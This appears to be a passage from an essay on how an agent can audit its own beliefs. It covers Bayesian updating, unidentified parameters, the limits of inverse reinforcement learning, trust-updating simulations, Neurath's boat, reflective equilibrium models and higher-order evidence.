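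Updating may not even lead to the best of the available hypotheses. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated regression problems in which the noise varied from point to point, but every model under consideration assumed constant noise. A simple model predicted best, yet as data accumulated, the posterior favoured more complicated models that predicted worse. To fix this, they raise the likelihood to a power below one, which makes the agent learn more slowly, and use the data to choose the power. This is another departure from Bayes' theorem, and the agent has to decide when to make it.

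### Quantities the data never separate

The technician has also been assuming that her thermometer's errors average out to zero, but it might have a constant bias. Let a be the store's deviation from its target and b the thermometer's bias. She gives them independent N(0,1) priors. However many readings she takes, their average only estimates the sum a + b.

Suppose the sum is 2. By symmetry, she estimates that a and b are both 1. Her belief about the difference a − b is still N(0,2), as it was before she took any readings. The covariance of a + b and a − b is the variance of a minus the variance of b, which is zero here. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so learning the sum, whatever its value, cannot change her belief about the difference.

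Suppose a colleague trusts the thermometer more, so he sets the variance of a to 1.99 and the variance of b to 0.01. Like the technician, he expects the sum to follow N(0,2), so they make the same predictions about every series of readings. Any predictive check will therefore pass both priors or fail both. But when the sum is 2, he estimates that the store is 1.99 degrees too warm, and she estimates 1 degree. His belief about a − b does move, from 0 to 1.98, but only because he assumed from the start that nearly all of any discrepancy would come from the store.

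Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when different values of it fit all possible data equally well. More data cannot help an agent choose between those values, just as an employer learns nothing by asking a bookkeeper whether he is honest if he would say yes either way. An agent that starts with odds of three to one between two such values will keep those odds however much data it sees. If it chose them badly, neither updating nor a predictive check can reveal the mistake.

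The technician can solve this problem by making a different kind of observation. If she puts the thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature she knows, she learns about b separately. The ice serves the same purpose as Roxanne's second gauge.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A similar problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's *reward function* (a numerical description of what it wants) from its behaviour. Researchers hope to use such methods to teach AI systems what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function.

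They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for acting in each situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week. She may want money and overestimate her chances, or she may know the odds and enjoy the excitement. She may even want to lose money and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help. All three accounts predict that she will buy a ticket next week.

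Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. Asking her what she wants would not help either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the observer would still need some assumption about how her answers relate to her wishes.

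One might expect Occam's razor to exclude the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, so they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy:

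- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a *penalty* of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior, which lists her real aims and characteristic mistakes, needs a longer program. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in that explanation produces an account that is almost as simple but says she wants the opposite of what she really wants. An observer who prefers simplicity therefore has little reason to reject the reversed account.

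The simplicity result is less exact than the first proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but its designer would already have to know which explanation was sensible. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that cannot be derived from observation. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share such assumptions.

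The result also limits what an agent can learn about its own preferences from its past choices. If it starts with the false belief that it always chooses well, it will infer that it wanted whatever it got, and its past choices will fit this conclusion perfectly.

Later work has mostly looked for assumptions strong enough to make the problem solvable. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that methods assuming a particular model of human behaviour can go badly wrong when the model is slightly off. It proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. This is like calibrating the thermometer in melting ice, and it works only if people behave similarly in tasks with unknown rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges that when the assumed decision model is wrong, its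 method still yields a definite reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

Beliefs add another unknown. Someone who saves nothing may care little about the future or may expect inflation to destroy her savings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, behaviour cannot identify a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future all at once. If a researcher can treat the reward as known, for instance because a player serving in a game wants to win it, he can learn more about the player's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) leaves the agent's picture of the world partly unknown and examines which actions remain possible in new situations, given the behaviour so far. All of these proposals still need assumptions that behaviour does not supply.

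### Priors that discount contrary evidence

The technician's prior for the thermometer's bias affects how much she learns from its readings. Similarly, an agent's prior about a source of testimony can affect how much the agent learns from that testimony, and may lead the agent to keep a false belief despite evidence against it.

Suppose a man is 99 per cent sure of a claim. A source then denies it ten times in a row. He thinks the source is either truthful, and always right, or random, and equally likely to affirm or deny the claim each time. He gives these even odds. If the claim is true, a truthful source would never have denied it, and a random one would have done so ten times with probability 1/1,024. If the claim is false, a truthful source would certainly have denied it. His probability for the claim should therefore be

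(0.99 × 0.5/1,024) / (0.99 × 0.5/1,024 + 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5/1,024)) ≈ 0.09.

Now suppose he takes a shortcut. After each report, he calculates new probabilities for the claim and for the source's truthfulness, but then treats the two as independent. The table compares the methods.

| Denials so far | Exact: claim true | Exact: source truthful | Short cut: claim true | Short cut: source truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
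| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.97 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.97 | almost 0 |

Both methods begin by lowering his trust in the source, which is reasonable because the first denial contradicts something he was nearly sure of. With the exact method, he also remembers that if the claim is false, the source is probably truthful. Ten identical reports are then hard to explain as chance, so he changes his mind about both the claim and the source. With the shortcut, he forgets this connection after every report. Each denial makes him trust the source less, so the next has less effect, and his belief in the claim settles at about 0.97.

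Exact updating does not always solve the problem. Suppose he thinks the source is either truthful or a consistent liar, again at even odds. A liar would deny a true claim every time, and a truthful source would deny a false one every time. Repeated denials are therefore equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so he stays 99 per cent sure of the claim however many he hears, and becomes 99 per cent sure that the source is lying. As with the store and the thermometer, the reports determine only a combination of two unknowns, and his belief about each still depends on his prior.

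Distrust of surprising reports can still be sensible. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative asks with probability 2/3 if she needs it and 1/3 if she does not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both requests are twice as probable if the sender is in need, so someone who trusted both messages completely would draw the same conclusion from each. But suppose a recipient starts at 0.5 that the sender is in need and allows a 1 per cent chance that the message comes from a fraudster, who always asks. His probability of need rises to about 0.66 for the relative but remains almost exactly 0.5 for the acquaintance. Noor and Yang show that such an agent can be fully Bayesian, though he may appear to be resisting evidence, and that such doubts can produce a form of confirmation bias.

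### Simulations of agents that update their trust

An agent that later learns the truth can check its sources' reports against it, as a manufacturer checks pregnancy test results against actual pregnancies. Often the agent cannot do this, because the question concerns a single event or because it never learns the answer. It may then judge a source by how well the source's reports fit its own present beliefs. People seem to judge sources this way. In the experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected, but there was mixed evidence that unexpected claims lowered their ratings.

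*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested this strategy by simulation. It used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which an agent has a probability distribution over how often a source is right. After each report, the agent updates this distribution and its belief in the claim separately, like the man who took the short cut. Each agent received ten reports from one source, and each combination of settings was run 1,000 times. These agents were compared with others that kept their trust fixed at 0.66.

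The agents that updated their trust were about as accurate as those that did not, and slightly less accurate when sources were right much more than half the time. Both kinds did badly when sources were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model allows for such sources. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent begins with a belief of 0.5 and average trust of 2/3, and hears the same falsehood twice. The first report raises its belief in the falsehood to 0.67 and leaves its trust unchanged. The second raises its belief to 0.80 and its trust to 0.70, because the report now agrees with what the agent already thinks. Agents did somewhat better when the researchers told them beforehand how often claims of that kind were true, but large errors remained for many settings.

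von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, followed groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds, with 100 runs for each setting. Some groups communicated and some did not. When the evidence was right 66 per cent of the time, communicating agents that updated their trust were ahead at first, but communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the trust-updating groups split into lasting camps. An agent that had come to believe the falsehood could decide that sources on the other side were usually wrong, and then count their reports as support for its own view. An isolated agent with fixed trust learns slowly, but it will eventually reach the truth if its evidence is independent and right more often than not.

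Later simulations in *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) used groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents and evidence that was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time. A group counted as polarised if at least one agent ended more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9 per cent sure that it was false. Updating trust and communicating each produced some polarisation alone. Together they produced more than the sum of their separate effects, especially in larger groups. No group polarised when its agents did neither.

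## Revising beliefs one at a time, as in Neurath's boat

An agent can judge a new report by how well it fits what the agent already believes. It can test its existing beliefs the same way, checking them one at a time against the rest. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, gave the best-known picture of this procedure. He compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, because they can never take it into dry dock and start again with the best materials.

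Neurath first used the boat image in 1913, in a paper on war economics, and History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences' *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language* (2013) describes it as recurring in his writings. In the 1921 version, quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Otto Neurath*, sailors who remove a beam must immediately replace it, using the rest of the ship as support. They can eventually replace every beam, but never all at once.

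### What Neurath used the image to deny

In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), Neurath used the boat image to argue against Rudolf Carnap, a fellow member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists. Carnap thought that science could start from some protocol sentences, which record observations, because they needed no verification. Neurath replied that we have no such starting point. A proper protocol sentence names an observer and what he perceived, so it already interprets what happened, and scientists may later have to discard it.

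Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he saw nothing in the room but a table, and with his right that he saw nothing but a bird. Scientists cannot accept both reports, so they must reject at least one, though they may be unable to tell which is wrong.

Neurath also denied that people have any special reason to keep their own observations. He thought that a person reading his own notes from yesterday is in the same position as when he reads someone else's, and may end up rejecting his own report in favour of another observer's. This is good advice for a self-audit, because the other observer may not make the same mistakes.

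Neurath gave no rule for choosing what to revise when beliefs conflict. He pictured a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a new sentence contradicts the laws and observations already built into it. The operator must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, objected in 1934 that if consistency were the test of truth, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook.

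W. V. Quine made the image famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He put the philosopher and the scientist in the same boat, meaning that philosophers cannot step outside our theories of the world to inspect them. He had already argued that we could revise any belief, even a law of logic, but that we usually prefer to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible. This preference helps us choose which belief to revise, but it also protects any assumption that many other beliefs depend on, whether or not it is true.

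### Testing a chronicle

The procedure that the image suggests has four steps:

1. Choose one belief and hold the others fixed.
2. Check whether it conflicts with them.
3. If it does, drop it or replace it with one that fits.
4. Choose another belief, and continue until no conflicts remain.

Suppose a historian relies on a medieval chronicle to date events in her town. She believes:

- **A.** Every date in the chronicle is right.
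- **B.** According to the chronicle, the bridge opened in 1310.
- **C.** The bridge's original timbers come from trees that were still growing in 1339.
- **D.** According to the chronicle, the church bell first rang in 1325.
- **E.** The bell's maker cast it in 1350.

A, B and C cannot all be true, and neither can A, D and E. If the historian begins with A, she finds that it conflicts with the other beliefs and drops it, which resolves both conflicts and lets her keep everything else. She has removed an assumption that she used to date everything in the town, while still relying on her other beliefs.

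But suppose she begins with C. It conflicts with A and B, so she decides that the tree-ring expert made a mistake. She turns to E, finds that it conflicts with A and D, and decides that she has misread the date on the bell. By the time she examines A, she has thrown out all the evidence against it, so she ends up trusting the chronicle completely.

She could examine the five beliefs in 120 orders. If she drops each belief that is still part of a conflict when she reaches it, she gives up A in 56 orders and keeps it in 64. If she picks an order at random, she is therefore more likely than not to keep A, even though it is the only belief whose removal would resolve both conflicts. She could avoid this by looking at all the conflicts before she drops anything, and then giving up as few beliefs as possible.

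Even this better rule works only if there is a conflict to find. Suppose the chronicle's dates are all 30 years too early and the historian's other dates come from it indirectly. The tree-ring expert matched his samples to wood from a building that the chronicle dates, so he concludes that the trees were still growing in 1309. The bell is dated 1320 because someone consulted the chronicle and engraved the date later. The historian can examine her beliefs in any order without finding a conflict, because she can compare only the gaps between events, and moving every date by 30 years leaves the gaps unchanged.

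She may even reject the truth if someone tells her. Suppose a friend correctly says that the bridge opened in 1340. She tests this date against the tree rings and an account book that shows the carpenters finishing a year after they cut the wood. It doesn't fit, so she rejects it. To accept it, she would have to correct all the dates together, and the procedure allows her to change only one. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath’s Ship Metaphor*, similarly object to the image itself, pointing out that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock, never at sea.

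An eclipse recorded in the chronicle would help, because astronomers can calculate when it happened without consulting the chronicle. If the chronicle's dates for several eclipses were all 30 years off, she would have a good reason to move every date at once.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use much the same procedure for norms and values. In 1955 Nelson Goodman applied it to rules of inference. He thought we should change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls later brought the method into moral philosophy and called its end point *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgements and principles fit together.

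A person starts with *considered judgements*, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have such judgements "at all levels of generality", not only about particular cases. He excluded judgements that people make without confidence, or while upset or frightened. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, the person also considers background theories, such as psychological theories of human motives. Sosa's reflective knowledge requires a similar kind of coherence among a person's beliefs about her own sources.

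The counter-inductor, who expects the opposite of what has usually happened, passes Goodman's version of the test. He makes only inferences that his rule permits and is willing to make all of them, so his judgements and principles fit together from the start. Wide reflective equilibrium does no better, because he will use the same rule to choose his background theories.

### Unreasonable starting judgements

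Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a person's views. They imagine someone who follows the method perfectly but starts with the judgement that people ought to occasionally kill at random. If his other judgements fit this one well enough, he can keep it and still reach equilibrium. They think his final view is unreasonable because his starting judgement was, and conclude that the method should start only from judgements that are already justified.

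Rawls's restrictions rule out some dreadful moral codes. A code that kept people constantly frightened would prevent them from making the calm judgements the method requires. But a person may calmly and confidently believe in random killing, so the restrictions do not exclude him.

Other defenders of the method want fewer restrictions. The political philosopher Carl Knight would include judgements a person makes without confidence, because they may capture something she comes to think important. He also doubts that she should have to discard every judgement she lacks evidence for. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can lead to reasonable commitments without a strong filter at the start, and that dropping even Rawls's weaker filter makes it more plausible.

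A person might revise their beliefs one at a time by using their good judgements to correct their bad ones. Suppose a man believes that killing people at random is acceptable, but also that killing always needs a justification. He will have to give up one of these beliefs. Which one he gives up depends on the rest of his views, and he may have very few good ones.

A better reply is that the filter would not help him. To start only from justified judgements, he would have to decide which of his judgements are justified, and he would no doubt include the one about killing. Kelly and McGrath's remedy therefore fails as a method of self-audit for the person who most needs it. Their objection still stands, because this reply gives no reason to think that his equilibrium justifies his view.

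The same difficulty can affect people with ordinary views if their judgements share a cause. For centuries, people found it obvious that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it. A theory in perfect equilibrium with all their judgements about motion would have been wrong. Our moral judgements may likewise come from quick habits of thought that work well enough in everyday life but mislead us about unusual cases.

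### A formal model

Critics have often complained that nobody has explained exactly what "fitting together" means. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) gives rules that a computer can follow. It represents a topic as a finite list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may contradict one another indirectly, but she cannot accept both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

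The model gives each combination of commitments C and theory T a total score:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to one. *Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how many of her starting commitments she has kept.

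Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a fraction that records how far she falls short:

- For account, x adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication she has not accepted. It then divides the sum by the number of sentences in the topic, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
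- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the topic.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences. A person starts with three judgements:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
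3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The fourth sentence states a general principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the push, but contradicts the judgement about diverting the trolley. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

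She could keep all three judgements and treat each as a separate principle. They imply four sentences, because they also imply that the general principle is false. If she accepts this implication too, her score is

0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × (1 − (2/4)²) + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.913.

If she instead adopts the general principle and accepts that the bystander must not divert the trolley, her score is

0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × (1 − (1/4)²) ≈ 0.994.

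The rules therefore lead her to give up her judgement about diverting the trolley. Many people would rather reject the principle, perhaps with good reason, but the model does not record how strongly a person holds each commitment. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think such weights would be easy to add.

To search for a high score, the program alternates between finding the best theory for the current commitments and finding the best commitments for that theory, and stops when neither step changes anything. The total score never falls, and the program always stops because there are only finitely many combinations. But it may stop at a combination that it could improve only by changing the theory and the commitments together, rather like the historian with her shifted dates.

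To test how often this happens, Beisbart and colleagues ran the program from 500 random sets of starting commitments on a topic with seven sentences. In 95 per cent of cases, it ended at a combination with the highest possible score. Of these, 75 per cent were *full* equilibria, in which the person accepts everything her theory implies and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

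They also gave the program five starting commitments that two incompatible principles account for equally well. The program breaks such ties at random, so two people with the same starting commitments and weights can end up with opposite principles, both with the highest possible score.

### How often different starting points converge

Freivogel used the model to test whether people with different starting commitments would come to agree. He generated 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences and a random set of arguments, and ran the program from two random starting points for each topic. About half of the 26,000 runs reached at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent had only one possible full equilibrium, however the program broke ties.

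Agreement between two people was much rarer. In 2,444 topics, each starting point led to a single full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these (27 per cent). Freivogel also counted how often two people's commitments were *compatible*, meaning they could all be true together. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase comes from people removing contradictions from their own commitments, since an inconsistent set is not compatible with anything.

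Freivogel thinks systematicity explains most of the convergence, because it leaves fewer attractive theories to choose from. His results for other weights support this. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which he tried every possible starting point in 30 topics.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs at the start | Compatible pairs at the end | Typical number of different equilibria per topic |
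|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

In Freivogel's simulations, agents agree more when they give more weight to simple theories and less to their starting commitments. This doesn't show that they are more likely to be right, because the sentences in the simulations have no content and so can't be true or false.

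Freivogel's second experiment provides a partial answer to some critics' claim that reflective equilibrium allows a person to justify anything. Each topic had 2,186 possible starting points. With his usual weights, a median of 870 led to a full equilibrium, and these reached a median of only 22 different equilibria, so the method eliminates most positions. But in all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. Learning only that a sentence belongs to some equilibrium therefore gives a person no reason to accept it rather than its negation.

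These figures probably understate how much the order of revision matters. At each step the program compares every possible theory or set of commitments, so its path can vary only when options tie. Someone who revises one belief at a time, as Goodman and Neurath described, has many more chances to take a different path.

Other simulations give little reason to expect more agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but they still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants, but could not say which version was best overall because the results depended so much on the weights and the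 number of sentences.

*Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, a chapter of their report, identifies a possible flaw in how the model measures systematicity. Any theory with a single principle scores the maximum, even if the principle implies nothing beyond itself. The program may therefore tend to select simple theories that explain very little.

Freivogel suggests that people who reach very different equilibria should suspect that they have not finished and re-examine their views in light of the disagreement. The people in his simulations cannot do this because they never learn what the others concluded.

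## Reasons for self-doubt and checks from outside the agent

An agent whose beliefs fit together may still learn something about itself that gives it reason to doubt them. For example, a pilot in a small, unpressurised plane might work out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices her altitude and realises that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Elga (2008) discusses a case like this in *Lucky to be rational*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

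The gauges and maps are the pilot's *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how reliable her judgement is. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and a friend on the ground who checks the same figures can ignore it. If her calculation is in fact correct, how confident should she be that she will reach Hawaii?

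### Moving to one's reliability

According to Steel (2015), people should match their confidence to the level their higher-order evidence indicates, whatever their first-order evidence supports. Philosophers call this view *calibrationism*. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) proposes a similar rule for disagreements between equally reliable people. Each should ask how likely she was, before thinking the question through, to be right given the circumstances of the disagreement.

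A calibrationist pilot treats her conclusion like a reading from a gauge that is right half the time. She disregards the calculation but can still use whatever she knew without it, so her confidence that she has enough fuel should return to what it was beforehand. That would be 0.5 if she had thought she was as likely to have enough as not, or 0.9 if she had thought it that probable because the ground crew nearly always fill the tank.

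Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, explains why someone might have to ignore their own correct reasoning. He imagines joining an experiment on a drug that ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles. It affects 80 per cent of people, who almost always give wrong answers but feel normal. He drinks some coffee and solves a practice puzzle, concluding that if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. The researchers then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

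He could reason that his answer is plainly right, that people who are susceptible to the drug almost never get the right answer, and that he must therefore be immune. If he is among the 20 per cent who are immune, all of this is true. But he has watched videos of susceptible people defending absurd answers with the same argument. Christensen points out that the argument is not circular in the usual ways, since it does not use the person's immunity as a premise and its rules of inference are valid whether or not he is immune. Christensen concludes that we need a further requirement to exclude it, which is that people must *bracket*, or set aside, at least some of the reasoning that the higher-order evidence calls into question.

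Bracketing makes people who reasoned well less accurate. Suppose 100 people take the drug, and the 20 who are immune answer correctly and the other 80 wrongly. If they all remain certain of their answers, their average Brier penalty (the squared error introduced earlier) is 0.8. If they all lower their confidence to 0.2, the average falls to 0.16, but the penalty for each immune person rises from 0 to 0.64. Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have both argued that higher-order evidence predictably leads ideal reasoners away from the truth. The evidence still helps the group as a whole, because most members are not ideal reasoners and none of them can tell whether he is one.

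### Why the first-order evidence may still count

Suppose the pilot's gauges and maps logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. Learning a fact about her altitude cannot remove that guarantee, so her total evidence still supports her conclusion as strongly as any evidence could. Schwarz makes the same point with the claim that 23 × 17 = 391. It has probability 1 given any evidence, so an agent who believes exactly what its evidence supports can never doubt it.

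Philosophers who think the first-order evidence still counts disagree about what else the pilot should believe. On *steadfast* views, she should remain confident both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Michael Titelbaum defends a similar position, on which a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires of her. On *level-splitting* views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others have defended, the pilot should remain confident about the fuel but doubt that her evidence supports that confidence. She would then be *epistemically akratic*, meaning she believes something she judges to be unjustified.

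Horowitz objects that akratic beliefs can lead to bootstrapping, which is what Roxanne did with her fuel gauge. If the pilot makes ten such calculations and stays confident each time, she can count ten successes and conclude that hypoxia never affected her. She would reach the same conclusion even if half her answers were wrong.

The main problem with using "believe what your evidence supports" in a self-audit is that an impaired pilot will think she is already doing so. Calibrationism is more usable because she can follow it without knowing whether her calculation is correct. But she still has to reason about the warning, and Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia does not affect that part of her reasoning. If hypoxia also made warnings seem unimportant to her, she would read her altitude correctly and carry on.

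### Learning where one's standards came from

The pilot doubts whether she has applied her standards properly. An agent may also learn something troubling about how it acquired its standards. Elga imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He went to Oxford and came to accept a distinction that philosophers at Harvard reject. He then learns that he would have rejected it too if the coin had landed the other way.

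Elga thinks the scholar's response should depend on how his school influenced him. If both schools teach the same standards, but students are too easily impressed by their own professors, then he has probably broken his own standards and should become less confident. If the schools instead teach *different* standards, which their students apply perfectly, Elga claims that the scholar has no special reason for doubt and may say that he was lucky to go to Oxford.

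Many readers will feel that he should be more worried. The two schools disagree, so at least one set of standards is wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is the other school's. Elga replies that this is only a vivid form of a general sceptical problem. Some sets of beliefs are coherent and stable but unjustified, and nobody has independent grounds for thinking that their own beliefs are not such a set. The coin toss draws attention to this problem but does not make it worse.

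If Elga is right, news about an agent's history is least useful when its foundational priors are at fault. An agent can discover that it has misapplied a standard by comparing its conclusions with that standard. But if training or upbringing gave it a bad standard and it applies that standard faithfully, it will find no conflict, and on Elga's account, learning about that history gives it no extra reason to look for one.

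Elga's critics offer a comparison with perception. Suppose someone learns that a coin toss last night decided whether scientists would put her brain in a vat and feed it false experiences. She obviously shouldn't conclude that she was lucky and avoided the vat. Elga answers that this person can step back from how things look to her and ask whether appearances are misleading. She can't step back in the same way from her final judgement about everything she knows, because she would need a further judgement to do so. Elga's answer explains why the scholar keeps relying on his standards, but it gives him no evidence that they are good.

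### Evolution and the origin of values

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Our ancestors who thought they ought to look after their children left more descendants than those who did not. Selection would have favoured this belief whether or not it was true. Street concluded that if some truths about value hold independently of what anyone thinks, evolution could have led us to believe them only by a remarkable coincidence. A defender of such truths could say that our ancestors survived because they could recognise them, but Street thought this a poorer scientific explanation than the simpler one that these beliefs led people to act in ways that left more descendants.

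Street argued against the theory that values are independent of our attitudes, and she did not conclude that we should stop caring for our children. Other philosophers have used similar *debunking arguments* to cast doubt on beliefs themselves, by explaining why people hold them in a way that does not require the beliefs to be true.

Katia Vavova replies that we need good independent reason to think we are mistaken. The drug experiment supplies such a reason because the researchers know the answers to the puzzles and can count how many people get them wrong. Nobody has an independent set of correct answers for the whole of morality. If we can use our moral beliefs, we can conclude that it is good to look after children and that evolution seems to have pushed us in the right direction. If we cannot use any of them, we do not know which direction is right, so we cannot tell whether evolution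 pushed us away from it.

Vavova's reply relies on a distinction, which Christensen also draws, between two possible requirements. The first is that people give up a belief unless they have independent reason to *trust* it. This would lead to widespread scepticism, since nobody has independent reason to trust all their moral beliefs, or perception, memory and reasoning together. The second is that people give up a belief only if they have independent reason to think it is *mistaken*. This avoids scepticism, but someone can lack a reason to think a belief is mistaken without having a reason to think it is true.

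### How much to set aside

An agent that examines a belief in light of higher-order evidence has to decide which of its other beliefs it may use. If it sets aside too few, it assumes what is in question, as the man who has taken the drug does when he uses his answer to show that he is immune. An agent that sets aside too many has nothing left with which to judge whether the belief is reliable. Vavova's reply about evolution relies on this second point, and Elga made a similar point about morality in 2007.

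The pilot avoids both problems because she doubts only one calculation. She can set it aside and still use what she knows about altitude, oxygen and other pilots' mistakes. Even then, it is hard to say exactly what she should set aside. Some facts about the calculation may bear on whether she made a mistake, for instance that it was unusually long, or that it implied the plane had more fuel than the tank can hold. She would be foolish to ignore these just because they concern the reasoning she doubts.

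Thomas Kelly objects that bracketing makes it too easy to be rational. A pilot who botched her calculation completely could learn about the hypoxia, lower her confidence to 0.5, and end up with the same belief as a pilot who calculated perfectly and then did the same. If both may ignore their first-order evidence, the first pilot's mistake no longer seems to matter. Christensen answers that we can still call the careful pilot more rational, because she did every step properly. That seems right as a judgement of the two pilots, but it doesn't help either pilot find out whether she calculated correctly.

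In the extreme case, an agent might get evidence that all its reasoning is unreliable. It would then have to use that reasoning to conclude that it should trust none of its reasoning. Some philosophers infer that such complete doubt is impossible, but doubt comes in degrees, and it is hard to say at what degree it stops making sense.

This suggests that the more of an agent's beliefs a fault affects, the fewer the agent can use to discover it. A counter-inductor, for example, expects the opposite of what has usually happened. If he sets aside this rule, he can no longer learn anything from its record of failures, and he may have no other reason to think it is mistaken. If he has none, Vavova's test allows him to keep the rule, just as it allows an inductor to keep hers.

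### Whether a method can recommend its own replacement

Calibrationism and the related advice to give ground when an equally capable person disagrees can themselves be doubted. Weatherson observes that some of his equally capable friends accept this advice while others, like him, reject it. Someone who follows the advice should therefore become less confident that she ought to follow it. Elga (2010) concludes in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that advice to give ground on every subject, including disagreement itself, is incoherent.

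Elga borrows Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, and *Smart Shopper* tells them to buy only toaster Y. If *Consumer Reports* also tells them to follow *Smart Shopper* instead, they cannot take all of its advice. Elga argues that an inductive method would be incoherent in the same way if it recommended a competing method over itself, because it would call for two incompatible responses to the same evidence.

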